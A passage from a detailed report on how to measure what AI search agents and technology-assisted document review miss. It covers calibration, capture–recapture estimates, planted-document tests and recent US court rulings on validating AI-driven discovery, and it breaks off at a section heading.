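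Including at least one supporting passage is much easier than including them all. The same supporting sets contained every supporting passage only 45.7% of the time. Recalibrating the sets to include all of them raised this to 91.6%, but the average set grew to 8.3 passages. One passage may be enough to alert a reviewer to the plumber's report, but an insurer adding up earlier claims needs every relevant passage.

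### Average guarantees and individual claims

An expected loss of 10%, like a recall bound over many queries, does not limit the loss for any one claim. Horchidan and colleagues note that guaranteeing recall for each individual query is impossible without restrictive assumptions or unlimited calibration data.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to limit the share of queries whose loss exceeds a chosen level. For example, the insurer could require that at most 5% of claims miss more than a tenth of their relevant documents. With 200 examples, it would have to choose a cut-off at which no more than nine miss that much. But it wouldn't know which new claims did.

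The basic guarantee also averages over the choice of examples, so an unlucky set of 200 could produce a cut-off that misses more than 10% in the long run. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger guarantee, under which the long-run error rate stays below the target with, say, 90% confidence over the choice of calibration examples. Its system answers from the model alone, answers with retrieval, or declines to answer, depending on how uncertain it is. The guarantee covers how often the accepted answers are wrong, not how much evidence the system missed.

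### When new claims differ from the examples

The guarantee can fail if the new claims are unlike the examples. Suppose the insurer calibrates on ordinary household claims, and after a storm 15% of new claims are unlike any of the examples. The search may still miss only 10% of the evidence on familiar claims, but it could miss all of it on the unfamiliar ones. The average loss could then be as high as 23.5% (0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 100%). A new search engine or document format, or a new model that writes different queries, could also invalidate the calibration.

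Jenkins and Cardei found large shortfalls on FEVER, another set of statements to check against Wikipedia. With an 80% target, the sets included a refuting passage only 67.3% of the time, despite calibration on other FEVER statements. They attribute this to differences between the Wikipedia pages used for the calibration and test statements. Shuffling the statements narrowed the gap but did not close it. When they calibrated on FEVER and tested on VitaminC, coverage of supporting passages was 77.9% against a 90% target.

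With a 95% target on FEVER, separate thresholds for different groups of pages raised coverage of supporting passages from 91.4% to 94.6%, although the researchers chose this remedy after seeing the shortfall. An insurer could likewise calibrate water damage and theft claims separately if it had enough labelled examples of each. If only the mix of claims has changed, and the insurer knows how, it can give more weight to examples of the kinds that have become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee. Reweighting would not help with a kind of claim that is missing from the examples.

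### Evidence missing from the labels

The calibration counts a document as missed only if someone has already identified it as relevant. Suppose each past claim has 40 relevant documents, but the experts listed only the 30 that an earlier search had found. A cut-off that returns 27 of the 30 and none of the other ten appears to have 90% recall, but its true recall is 67.5%. Adding more past claims with the same gap would not correct the error.

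The insurer might calibrate on claims that went to court, where both sides had looked hard for evidence. The lists of evidence for these claims would probably be more complete, but disputed claims may differ from ordinary ones, so the calibration might not carry over. It would be better to choose past claims at random and have people or models search each one much more thoroughly than the agent does, using different methods. This would be expensive, but the insurer could reuse the labels whenever it changed the search engine, as long as the claims and documents remained similar.

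Two-sided calibration has a similar limit, because it can select only from the passages the search retrieved. In a small test of a complete system, Jenkins and Cardei retrieved eight passages for each of 60 questions and split the generated answers into 194 statements. The search found no supporting passage for 176 of them. That count overstates how badly the search performed, because 170 of the statements were remarks about missing context, not ordinary factual claims. But the system labelled more than half of the unsupported statements as supported. It also did not abstain on any of the 142 statements for which the search had found neither supporting nor refuting evidence.

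## Estimating misses when the documents cannot be listed

To sample the documents a search missed, an auditor needs a list of everything the search could have found. Nobody has such a list for the open web, and a list of a changing database soon goes out of date. The auditor can instead compare two independent searches, a method called capture–recapture, or plant documents and see whether the agent finds them. Both methods can expose a poor search, but they cannot show that a search was thorough, because the documents it missed may be harder to find than any the auditor knows about.

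### Why the web is hard to audit

Suppose the claims agent also searches the web, perhaps for safety recalls of the customer's dishwasher hose. The auditor can save every page the agent saw but can't get a list of the pages it didn't see from the search service.

Even a large crawl is incomplete. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, studied twice-yearly crawls of German university websites, each of about 100 million records. They estimate that a crawl captured 46% of the pages it could have reached, and that 27% of page addresses were replaced each year.

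Repeating the agent's search doesn't recreate the original conditions either. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) notes that the same query can return different extracts, rankings and websites on different days, because the web changes and the search provider updates its software without notice. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, compared the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity cited for the same prompts on consecutive days. On average, only a third of the pages cited across the two days were cited on both.

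### Capture–recapture

Biologists developed capture–recapture to count wild animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If the second batch includes half of the marked animals, it probably contains about half of the whole population. With documents, two searches take the place of the two catches:

*N* = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose search A finds 40 relevant documents, search B finds 30, and 20 are in both. B found half of A's documents, so B's 30 should be about half of the total. The estimated number of relevant documents, *N*, is therefore 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two searches found 50 different documents, so both missed about 10. With numbers this small, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 50 to 70.

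If there are another 60 relevant documents that neither search can reach, perhaps because they are behind a login, the true total is 120, and the two searches together found 42% of the documents instead of 83%. The estimate remains 60, with the same interval, because A still finds 40, B still finds 30, and 20 are still in both.

The formula relies on four assumptions, which *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out:

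- The collection doesn't change between the searches.
- Every document has the same chance of being found, and that chance is above zero.
- The searches are independent.
- The auditor correctly recognises when both searches have found the same document.

The 60 unreachable documents violate the second assumption, and web searches can violate all four. For example, if the auditor fails to match five of the 20 shared documents because they appear at different addresses, the estimate rises from 60 to 80.

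### How well it has worked in medical reviews

Medical researchers have used capture–recapture to check whether they found all the studies on a question. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) compared a database search for clinical trials in one diabetes journal with a hand search of the same issues. They estimated that there were 160 trials, including two that neither search had found, with an interval of zero to six for the number missed. Conditions were favourable because the journal was a fixed collection and the two searches missed articles for different reasons. The hand search missed some through human error, and the database search missed those with poor indexing or vague abstracts.

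Results for wider searches are less stable. Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, found 174 potentially useful articles on trauma care in two databases and estimated a total of 186, with an interval from 180 to 194. A third database brought the number found to 186, equal to the first estimate of the total, but the new estimate was 236, with an interval from 211 to 284, entirely above the old one.

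The intervals can also be too wide to be useful. Lane, Dykeman and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture as a tool for estimating the number of articles available*, found 38 studies for a review of intensive-care ward rounds and estimated a total of 48. The interval ran from 39 to 131, so their recall could have been anywhere from 29% to 97%. The estimate also depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a review for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another estimated 127 from the same data.

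These studies had no complete list against which to check their estimates. *Searching two or more databases decreased the risk of missing relevant studies* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2022) provides data for a rough check. It covers 60 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for thorough reviews of medical evidence, and records which of their 2,080 included references three databases would have found. The table applies the capture–recapture formula to the paper's totals.

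| Databases searched | References found | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE and Embase | 1,531 | 41 | 549 |
| MEDLINE and CENTRAL | 1,628 | 28 | 452 |
| Embase and CENTRAL | 1,656 | 52 | 424 |

The formula underestimates the misses by a factor of 8 to 16. Combining 60 reviews probably makes the error larger, because some topics are easier than others in every database. But about half of the references that MEDLINE and Embase missed were in neither database, so no comparison of the two could have revealed them.

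When Ewald and colleagues limited the search to the three databases combined, the original authors said the missing evidence would have reversed the conclusion of one review and made the conclusions of three others impossible to draw.

### Why similar searches underestimate what is missing

Two searches that use the same index cannot find anything outside it. Two agents that use the same model may write similar queries and miss the same unusually worded documents. If both searches find exactly the same 40 documents, the formula estimates a total of 40, however many they missed.

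Even when two searches work independently, the estimate can be too low if some documents are harder for both to find. Suppose there are 100 relevant documents, and each search finds 80% of the 50 easy ones and 20% of the 50 hard ones. Each search then finds 50 documents, and about 34 are in both, mostly easy ones. The formula gives a total of about 74. Together the searches found 66 different documents, so the estimated number missed is about eight, but the true number is 34.

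The same problem affected an early estimate of the size of the web. According to Paris and colleagues, Lawrence and Giles compared six search engines in 1998 and recognised that their estimate was a minimum, because the engines tended to index the same pages. A later analysis that allowed for this gave an estimate about 2.5 times as large.

The formula can instead give too high a total if the searches specialise. An agent that searches court records and one that searches news sites may find few of the same documents, even if they find everything between them. It is better to compare two searches of the court records and, separately, two searches of the news.

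In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) prove that the number of misses estimated from overlap is a minimum, and the resulting recall a maximum, if a relevant document found by one agent is at least as likely as other relevant documents to be found by another. In their example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those as relevant. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not select, the first two each selected 30 that the other did not, and both selected another six. Under the condition above, all three reviewers therefore missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 relevant papers, and recall is at most 120/270, or 44%. Recall could be as low as 13%, because all 800 unselected papers might be relevant.

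Low overlap is therefore a useful warning, but high overlap is not reassuring.

Using more than two searches can help. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, had five classifiers search 2,481 documents, of which 120 were relevant. After 500 documents, the classifiers had found 92 relevant ones, 40 by only one classifier and 33 by exactly two. Chao's formula estimates the number missed as 40² / (2 × 33), or about 24, which gives a total of 116, close to the actual 120. However, every classifier could reach every document, which is not true of web searches.

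### How much AI agents' searches overlap

Recent studies measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. It is 0 when the sets share nothing and 1 when they are identical.

In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The reports cited a median of 79 web pages, but two reports typically shared only one or two of them (a median overlap of just over 0.01). Overlap was higher, at 0.12, for the organisations, products and other named things the reports mentioned. New names kept appearing at a nearly steady rate up to the tenth report.

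Different products also cite different pages. Tannenbaum, whose company monitors citations in AI search, compared ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on 15 commercial prompts. The average overlap was 0.008, and 85% of the comparisons had no page in common. The capture–recapture formula is undefined in those cases because it divides by zero. Overlap was higher but still low in some other studies. Tannenbaum cites *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which used 11,500 queries and found an average overlap below 0.2 between the sources of Google Search, its AI Overviews and Gemini.

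These figures don't show how much evidence the agents missed. Two pages may report the same fact, and a cited page may be unimportant. An auditor who put Pykälä and Kaski's figures into the formula would get a total in the thousands, but that total would estimate the pages the agent might cite, not the evidence a reader needs. Before using the formula, the auditor has to judge which documents are relevant and group those that provide the same evidence.

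Repeated runs can look very similar when researchers count only relevant studies. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) compared the studies that three chatbots cited with those included in Cochrane reviews. The table shows the recall an auditor would infer from two runs of the same chatbot by assuming that the runs were independent and found equal numbers of studies.

| Chatbot | Overlap between runs | Recall inferred from overlap | Measured recall |
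|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 0.80 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.61 | 76% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.56 | 72% | 17% |

The inferred figures are rough because they rely on average overlaps, but all three are far too high. Each chatbot tends to find the same studies again and miss the same ones, so running it twice is a poor way to estimate its recall.

### Planting documents

A planted-document test checks whether an agent finds evidence that the auditor knows is there. If the planted documents are typical of all relevant documents, the share the agent finds is an estimate of its recall.

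A random sample of real relevant documents, like the one in Lewis and colleagues' stopping rule, would be ideal, but drawing it requires a list of the collection. Without a list, the auditor has to use documents found some other way, such as reports that customers supplied after the insurer wrongly decided their claims.

For a changing database, the auditor can add these documents to a test copy, editing names and dates to fit the claim. How the auditor places them affects what the test measures:

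- Each document should arrive in its usual format and folder and go through the normal indexing process. A scanned report should remain a scan.
- The auditor should keep the original wording and not add a helpful title or claim number.
- Each test claim should usually contain only one planted document, because finding one could lead the agent to another.
- The people who tune the agent should not know which documents the auditor planted.

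The auditor can't test the agent this way on the open web, because a false recall notice could mislead other people and the search engine might never index it. Adding the notice directly to the agent's search results would test only whether the agent opens and uses it. A better test uses real pages that an expert found without the agent's search engine, because a test built with that engine would leave out everything the engine can't find.

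Suppose the agent finds 18 of 20 planted documents. The find rate is 90%, and the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 72%. Both rates apply only to documents like the planted ones. If half of the real evidence is like them, and the agent finds 90% of that half but only 30% of the other, its overall recall is 60%.

Planted documents may be easier to find than real ones. An auditor who writes a plumber's report for the test will probably use clean text and obvious words, such as "slow leak", and may not think to imitate a bad scan or use the phrase "weeping joint". In the data from Ewald and colleagues, the searches missed some references that were in the databases. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references found. The missed references also tended to be older. A test that used only recent papers with clear abstracts would have made the searches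 look better than they were.

Planted documents can be harder to find than real ones, for example if no emails refer to them. But a low find rate on documents that should be easy to find is strong evidence of a poor search. In *TaxoBench*, for example, the best agent found 21% of the papers it had to find, though many of them were probably well known.

### What a second search can prove

If a second search finds a relevant document that the agent didn't, the agent missed it, whether or not the two searches were independent. The auditor only has to confirm that the document is relevant and was available when the agent searched, since a web page may have appeared or changed later.

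*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of research papers, gives an example from the screening stage. A second reader checked 122 of the 591 papers that remained excluded and found seven proven misses, papers that belonged in the review. Because the excluded papers were on a list, the researchers could also estimate an error rate of 4.5% for the whole group, or about 27 papers. They point out that the estimate does not cover papers their queries never returned. An auditor of a web search can likewise sample the results the agent received and rejected, even though nobody can list the rest of the web.

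A second search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because it may have missed the same document as the first. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent missed one important document. If the second search would find such a document half the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 18%. If it would find the document only 10% of the time, perhaps because it uses the same model and index, the chance falls only to 28%. The auditor can estimate how often the second search would succeed by testing it on planted documents that the first search missed.

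The second search should therefore be as different from the first as possible. A person may be a better second searcher than another model. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions on 316 eligible records. Seven records appeared in only one set, always one made by people. But the researchers could not count records that every original screening process missed, so this doesn't show that people found everything the models did.

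Ewald and colleagues recommend methods that depend less on an index, such as following citations and contacting experts. For the kitchen claim, the auditor could ask the customer which plumbers had looked at the sink. That might uncover the missing report even if no search engine had indexed it.

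## What courts have accepted as validation of a search

American law requires a document search to be reasonable and proportionate but sets no minimum recall. Judges have accepted searches by keyword, TAR and, since mid-2026, generative AI. They disagree about how much the searching side must measure and whether the other side may see the results. In 2025, one judge ordered a company to sample every part of its review. In 2026, another refused to make a company disclose its elusion estimates, because the other side had not identified a specific deficiency in the documents it received.

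### The legal standard

Two parts of Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure matter most. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to what is proportionate to the case's needs. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign each response, certifying that a reasonable inquiry supports it. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that the rule has never required lawyers to read every document. When software makes most of the decisions, whether the inquiry was reasonable depends largely on how the lawyers wrote the software's instructions, sampled its results and recorded their checks.

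A lawyer who signs therefore certifies the effort put into the search, not its recall. A lawyer can sign honestly after a search that missed most of the relevant documents, as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study would have done. Grossman and Cormack cite a later experiment by Dostert and Kelly in which most participants thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, but their average recall was 7%.

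Even before technology-assisted review (TAR) existed, judges asked for more than a lawyer's impression that a search had worked. In the *Seroquel* litigation (2007), a federal court in Florida held that lawyers who search by keyword must use "sampling and other quality assurance techniques". Judges in Maryland and New York made similar demands in 2008 and 2009.

Recall figures in these disputes are usually targets that one side proposes, and recent ones range from 70% to 85%. But judges weigh recall alongside cost, deadlines and the importance of what is missing. Ahmadia and colleagues likewise advise lawyers not to define a complete review by a fixed recall target.

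### How courts came to accept TAR

Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first opinion approving TAR, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, in 2012. (Magistrate judges handle most discovery disputes in federal courts.) The opinion allowed TAR in suitable cases with many documents, provided that the lawyers followed a reasonable process with quality control (Peck 2026, *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*). Many lawyers had been waiting for a court to go first. Peck wrote that they no longer needed to worry about being the "guinea pig" (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*).

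In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck wrote that it was "now black letter law", meaning settled, that courts would let a producing party (the side handing over documents to the requesting party) use TAR if it wanted to. But in the same opinion, quoted in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026), he described decisions on disclosure as "split" where the parties had not agreed to be transparent.

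Grossman and Cormack list later approvals of TAR by courts in Ireland (*Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn*, 2015), England (*Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*, 2016) and Australia (*McConnell Dowell v. Santam*, 2016). In *Pyrrho*, both sides had agreed to use the software, so the court did not have to settle a dispute over how to test it. Grossman and Cormack say that all these courts relied, directly or indirectly, on their 2011 study of the TREC Legal Track, which supports the general idea of TAR better than it supports any particular tool.

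These rulings approved a search method without specifying how to measure what it missed. The 2018 *Broiler Chicken* order did specify this, by requiring a blind sample of documents from every stage of the review. Requesting parties now ask for this design.

### The Insulin Pricing order

The *Insulin Pricing* litigation combines many lawsuits accusing drug makers and pharmacy benefit managers (the companies that run prescription plans) of conspiring to inflate insulin prices. One defendant, Express Scripts, planned to use TAR software that keeps learning from reviewers' decisions. The plaintiffs objected to parts of the plan before the review began, and Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh ruled on the objections in April 2025. The table is based on eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025).

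| Issue | Plaintiffs' proposal | Express Scripts' proposal | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Use all the reviewers' decisions | Have the option of using only quality-checked decisions near the end | Use all decisions for most of the review, then give notice before any change and wait for a ruling if the plaintiffs object |
| Stopping | Pause to validate when successive batches are at most 10% relevant | Decide during the review | Decide during the review |
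| Validation | Sample all the documents subject to TAR | Use an elusion sample that leaves out documents already checked for quality | Sample all the documents, as in *Broiler Chicken* |
| Disclosure | Hand over the relevant documents in the samples and say which group each came from | Hand over the documents only | Too early to require the groups |
| Recall | Aim for 70–80% or higher | Aim for 70% or higher, without a binding commitment | Express Scripts' aim is reasonable at this stage |

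Express Scripts won on stopping and on the recall target but lost on validation. Singh wrote that the company's validation method could produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". Under the order, as quoted by ACEDS, the producing party "must still satisfy the Court that its approach to TAR validation is reasonable". However, Singh was reluctant to impose the plaintiffs' measurements and accepted that a producing party is usually best placed to choose how it searches.

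The ruling on validation probably matters more than the one on the target. In a hypothetical review described by the consultant Douglas Forrest, recall was 76% when estimated with an elusion test and 37% when estimated from the full sample. The same review would meet a 70% target under Express Scripts' original plan but fall far short of it under the plan Singh ordered.

The ruling on disclosure limits what the plaintiffs can check. They can compare the sampled documents with the ones they received to see which relevant documents the review missed. But unless they know which group each document came from, they can't tell whether a reviewer rejected a missed document or the software never sent it for review. Without that information, they also can't recalculate recall, because documents from different groups carry different weights.

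Forrest reports in the ACEDS article that another court, in the litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, had already rejected an elusion-only plan and required samples of the same sizes as in *Broiler Chicken*. This needs checking against that court's docket, because the article's footnote lists the order, dated May 2024, under the *Insulin Pricing* case number. eDiscovery Today's account gives some support, since it compares the stopping rule that the insulin plaintiffs wanted to one in the Uber litigation, but it doesn't confirm how Uber had to validate its review. Forrest has also advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases.

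### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising professional social networking and overcharging them. In May 2026, LinkedIn gave them 25 search strings it would use to narrow down its documents. It also disclosed that Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, would then decide which remaining documents were relevant. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn said that it had used no training set, that the tool made the final decisions, and that people checked samples from each category of its results. The tool was to review 204,444 documents.

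The plaintiffs asked for three things:

- a ban on narrowing the documents by keyword first
- an order to run the tool on all the files of the 19 employees whose documents were being searched
- disclosure of elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the tool's decisions

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three in an order filed on July 1, 2026. On the first, she noted that the plaintiffs had never shown that the 25 strings were too narrow, and told both sides to discuss the strings within 21 days. On the second, she found the cost disproportionate. Two employees' files came to about 800 gigabytes, and all 19 employees' would have come to several terabytes.

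Beeler denied the third request for two reasons. First, the parties' agreed order on electronic documents required them only to disclose that they were using TAR. She treated Relativity aiR as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had complied. Second, she considered the request "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched rather than into the facts of the case. Courts allow this only if the requesting party shows a "specific deficiency" in what it received. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents the tool would review, which Beeler held was not enough.

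Peck calls this the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. That is true only in a limited sense, because the plaintiffs never challenged that use and Beeler did not rule on whether the tool was accurate. Toal and colleagues, who welcome the decision, say that Beeler "did not declare that it was approving the use of AI". The order does not bind other courts.

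The ruling on keywords may have hidden a larger loss of documents than the ruling on elusion estimates. According to figures collected by Grossman and Cormack, keyword searches in the TREC Legal Track had an average recall of 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. LinkedIn's search strings may have done much better, but at the highest of those rates, 43% of the relevant documents would never have reached the tool, and an elusion estimate for the tool's own decisions would not have counted them.

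*In re Biomet* (2013), one of the precedents Beeler cited for keyword narrowing, is also a poor guide to how many relevant documents such narrowing misses. The judge concluded that the search had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". Grossman and Cormack object that the keywords alone had an estimated recall of about 60%, so the recall of the whole process, after TAR and human review, must have been substantially lower.

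### Why judges defer to the searching side

Judges assume that producing parties are best placed to decide how to search, because they know their own files, systems and staff. The Sedona Principles, an influential set of guidelines written by lawyers and judges, take the same position. Investigating a search costs money and usually reveals nothing about who should win the case. If any requesting party could demand an audit, many would do so to delay the case or raise the other side's costs. The producing party's lawyer has also signed a certificate and risks penalties if the inquiry behind it was not reasonable.

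These are good reasons not to order a full investigation in every case, but weaker reasons for withholding a number that the producing party already has or could easily calculate. LinkedIn already had people checking samples from each category of the tool's results, presumably including the documents it rejected. Estimating the elusion rate from those samples and disclosing it would have taken little extra work and cost far less than running the tool on several terabytes of files.

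The larger difficulty is that the requesting party has to show that documents are missing before it can see the measurement that would show whether any are. ComplexDiscovery describes this as an asymmetry, since only the producing party holds the data needed to measure elusion. The rule therefore works best for missing documents that the requesting party already knows about. Suppose the insurer's customer sues over the kitchen claim. The customer may know about the plumber's report, because the plumber came to the house, and can point out that it is missing. But the customer can't point to an internal email that only the insurer's staff have seen.

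Requesting parties can still look for indirect evidence of missing documents. Forrest suggests checking for unexplained gaps in dates, emails that mention an attachment nobody produced, and participants in relevant conversations whose files nobody searched. Requesting parties can also compare what they received with public records or third-party documents. Forrest expects AI to make these checks affordable for small legal teams. The checks can expose a careless search, but finding nothing proves little, as with a second search of the web.

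An insurer auditing its own agent doesn't face this obstacle, because it can sample its excluded pool at any time. A customer who wants to know what the agent missed is in much the same position as the plaintiffs in *Schulte*.

### A different result the next day

On July 2, 2026, Thomas Hixson, another magistrate judge in the same district, let a requesting party see some of the other side's decisions. The case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber Technologies*, also involved TAR but is separate from the passenger litigation. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said it was a quarter of the way through. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, calculated a total of about 72,000, which it called "shockingly low". Uber replied that the one-quarter figure excluded its Slack messages and that the total would be nearer 156,000.

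eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) describes what the FTC asked for. Hixson refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, because Uber had only 11 days left to finish. But he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked not relevant when they first trained the software. The reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents relevant. Uber said this was because its search terms were broad, and the FTC suspected that the reviewers were too strict. "There is no real way to answer that question without data," Hixson wrote.

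Uber objected that the documents would reveal its lawyers' thinking, which the law protects as "work product". Hixson answered that the documents marked relevant would reveal it just as much, so by Uber's reasoning no party would ever have to produce anything. Both sides cited *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), where the court had also ordered a sample of 300.

A sample of 300 is enough to detect whether reviewers were far too strict about what they marked relevant. Of every 100 documents, Uber's reviewers had marked about 10 relevant and 90 not relevant. If 30 of the 300 sampled documents were relevant, then about 9 of those 90 would be too. The reviewers would have recognised only about 53% of the relevant documents they reviewed. If none of the 300 were relevant, the FTC could be 95% confident that the reviewers had recognised at least 92%. Both figures assume that the documents marked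 relevant really were. The sample can't show how many relevant documents the software never sent to reviewers.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The FTC could not name a missing document, but it had a reason for suspicion, and it asked for documents rather than performance figures. The *Schulte* plaintiffs had an agreed order that required little disclosure, and Berman and colleagues suggest that courts may decide differently without such an order. Still, Hixson accepted an unusually low number as grounds for looking further, while Beeler did not accept a large one.

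Judges have also ordered this kind of check on individual plaintiffs. *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* (Favro, 2026) describes a June 2025 order in the Uber passenger litigation that let Uber review samples of some plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute their lawyers' decisions about relevance. The court acknowledged that this departed from normal practice, but reasoned that the relevance of a social media post can be subjective. Relevance can also be subjective for many documents in an ordinary review.

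### Getting the measurements by agreement

A requesting party can avoid the problem by negotiating for the measurements before the search starts. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, also in the Northern District of California, the parties agreed to share the prompts they gave to AI tools, their elusion rates and their validation calculations. If one side wanted to combine keywords with an AI tool, it had to say so in advance and compare the results with and without the keywords. The other side could sample what the keywords had excluded.

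That list is almost the same as the one the *Schulte* plaintiffs failed to get, as Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) points out. The parties in *Schulte* negotiated their order in 2023 without considering AI review, and never tried to amend it. The *Cerebras* order also treats generative AI as separate from TAR, whereas Beeler treated it as TAR. Courts have therefore yet to settle which disclosure rules apply when an order doesn't mention AI.

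Negotiation depends on bargaining power and can fail. In the *Zelis* antitrust litigation in Massachusetts, the parties' *Joint Progress Report* (2026) lists the TAR protocol among the issues still unresolved in July 2026. An individual customer has even less power to negotiate how an insurer checks its agent, though a regulator or a large business client could require sampling from the start.

### When an expert relies on an AI search

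A November 2026 ruling in Connecticut concerns a use of AI closer to the claims agent's. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises*, an environmental group is suing over a Shell fuel terminal. Its expert witness, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, worked with a research assistant who used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter documents. Oreskes testified that she used AI "as a sieve" to find everything that could be relevant to a question.

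District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld an order to disclose the AI prompts that an expert's team used to choose which documents the expert would read. Federal rules require an expert's report to give the basis for its opinions, and Oliver held that this basis includes the prompts. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), nobody had kept a complete record of them. The deadline to comply was December 18.

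Shell was entitled to the prompts without first having to find a missing document. In *Schulte*, LinkedIn's tool only selected documents to hand over, whereas Oreskes drew conclusions from the documents that the AI selected, as an agent does when it decides a claim. But prompts show only what the AI was asked to find. They could show that nobody asked about slow seepage, for instance, but not whether the AI had overlooked a report that used the words "weeping joint".

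### Does recall show that a model understood the documents?

Before *Schulte*, Peck played the judge in a mock dispute over Relativity aiR at a legal technology conference and ruled that the tool's recall and precision were enough to make the review defensible. Cameron, in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objects that these figures "measure retrieval" and "do not measure interpretation". Lawyers could hand over the right documents even if the model wrote inaccurate summaries, gave bad reasons for withholding privileged documents, or steered the lawyers away from an important witness.

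The objection is less convincing for the task in *Schulte*. A model has to interpret a document to decide whether it is relevant, so a model that often misreads documents will misclassify many of them. If an expert judged a blind sample, those errors would show up as low recall or low precision. The model might sometimes identify a relevant document for a bad reason, but the requesting party would still receive it.

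When a model does more than sort documents, a high recall figure can't validate its summaries or decisions, which need a separate check against the documents. For example, an AI agent handling an insurance claim could find every relevant document, including the plumber's report, and still approve the claim wrongly because it misread "weeping joint", which means a slow leak, as a sudden leak.

Cameron also notes that the same prompt can give materially different results an hour later, so lawyers can't apply one run's recall figure to another, even on the same documents.

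### Using AI output as evidence

When a court accepts a search, it accepts a way of finding documents. Each document still has to qualify as evidence on its own, and the jury doesn't have to trust the software that found it. If a party instead offers the AI's conclusion as evidence, such as a finding that a leak was gradual, the court has to ask whether that conclusion is reliable, and *Schulte* doesn't support admitting it.

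Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the reliability standard for expert witnesses and covers AI that an expert relies on. It is less clear what standard applies when someone without expertise presents the output, such as a technician who types in a question and prints the answer. Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying similar requirements to the AI output itself. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that an AI process can't be cross-examined and that its faults may be hidden in the program.

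The latest draft would require the party offering the output to show that it:

- will help the judge or jury
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output, and would have to give the other side notice. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof of reliability. Some commenters on an earlier draft suggested unbiased validation tests as such proof.

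The requirement of "sufficient facts or data" is the closest to the problem of missed evidence. The draft's explanatory note also lists "incompleteness" among the possible faults of AI analysis. If an insurer offered its agent's conclusion in court, the other side could argue that the agent had never retrieved the plumber's report. But the draft sets no minimum for how much of the relevant evidence an AI system must have found, and no method for measuring it.

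The rule is far from taking effect and may never do so. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The comment period ended in February 2026. Civil liberties and bar groups told the committee that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others thought the rule premature, and the American Bar Association called it redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

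In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but recommended no action on it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium to consider, among other things, whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* had described officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

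### Nobody certifies the tools

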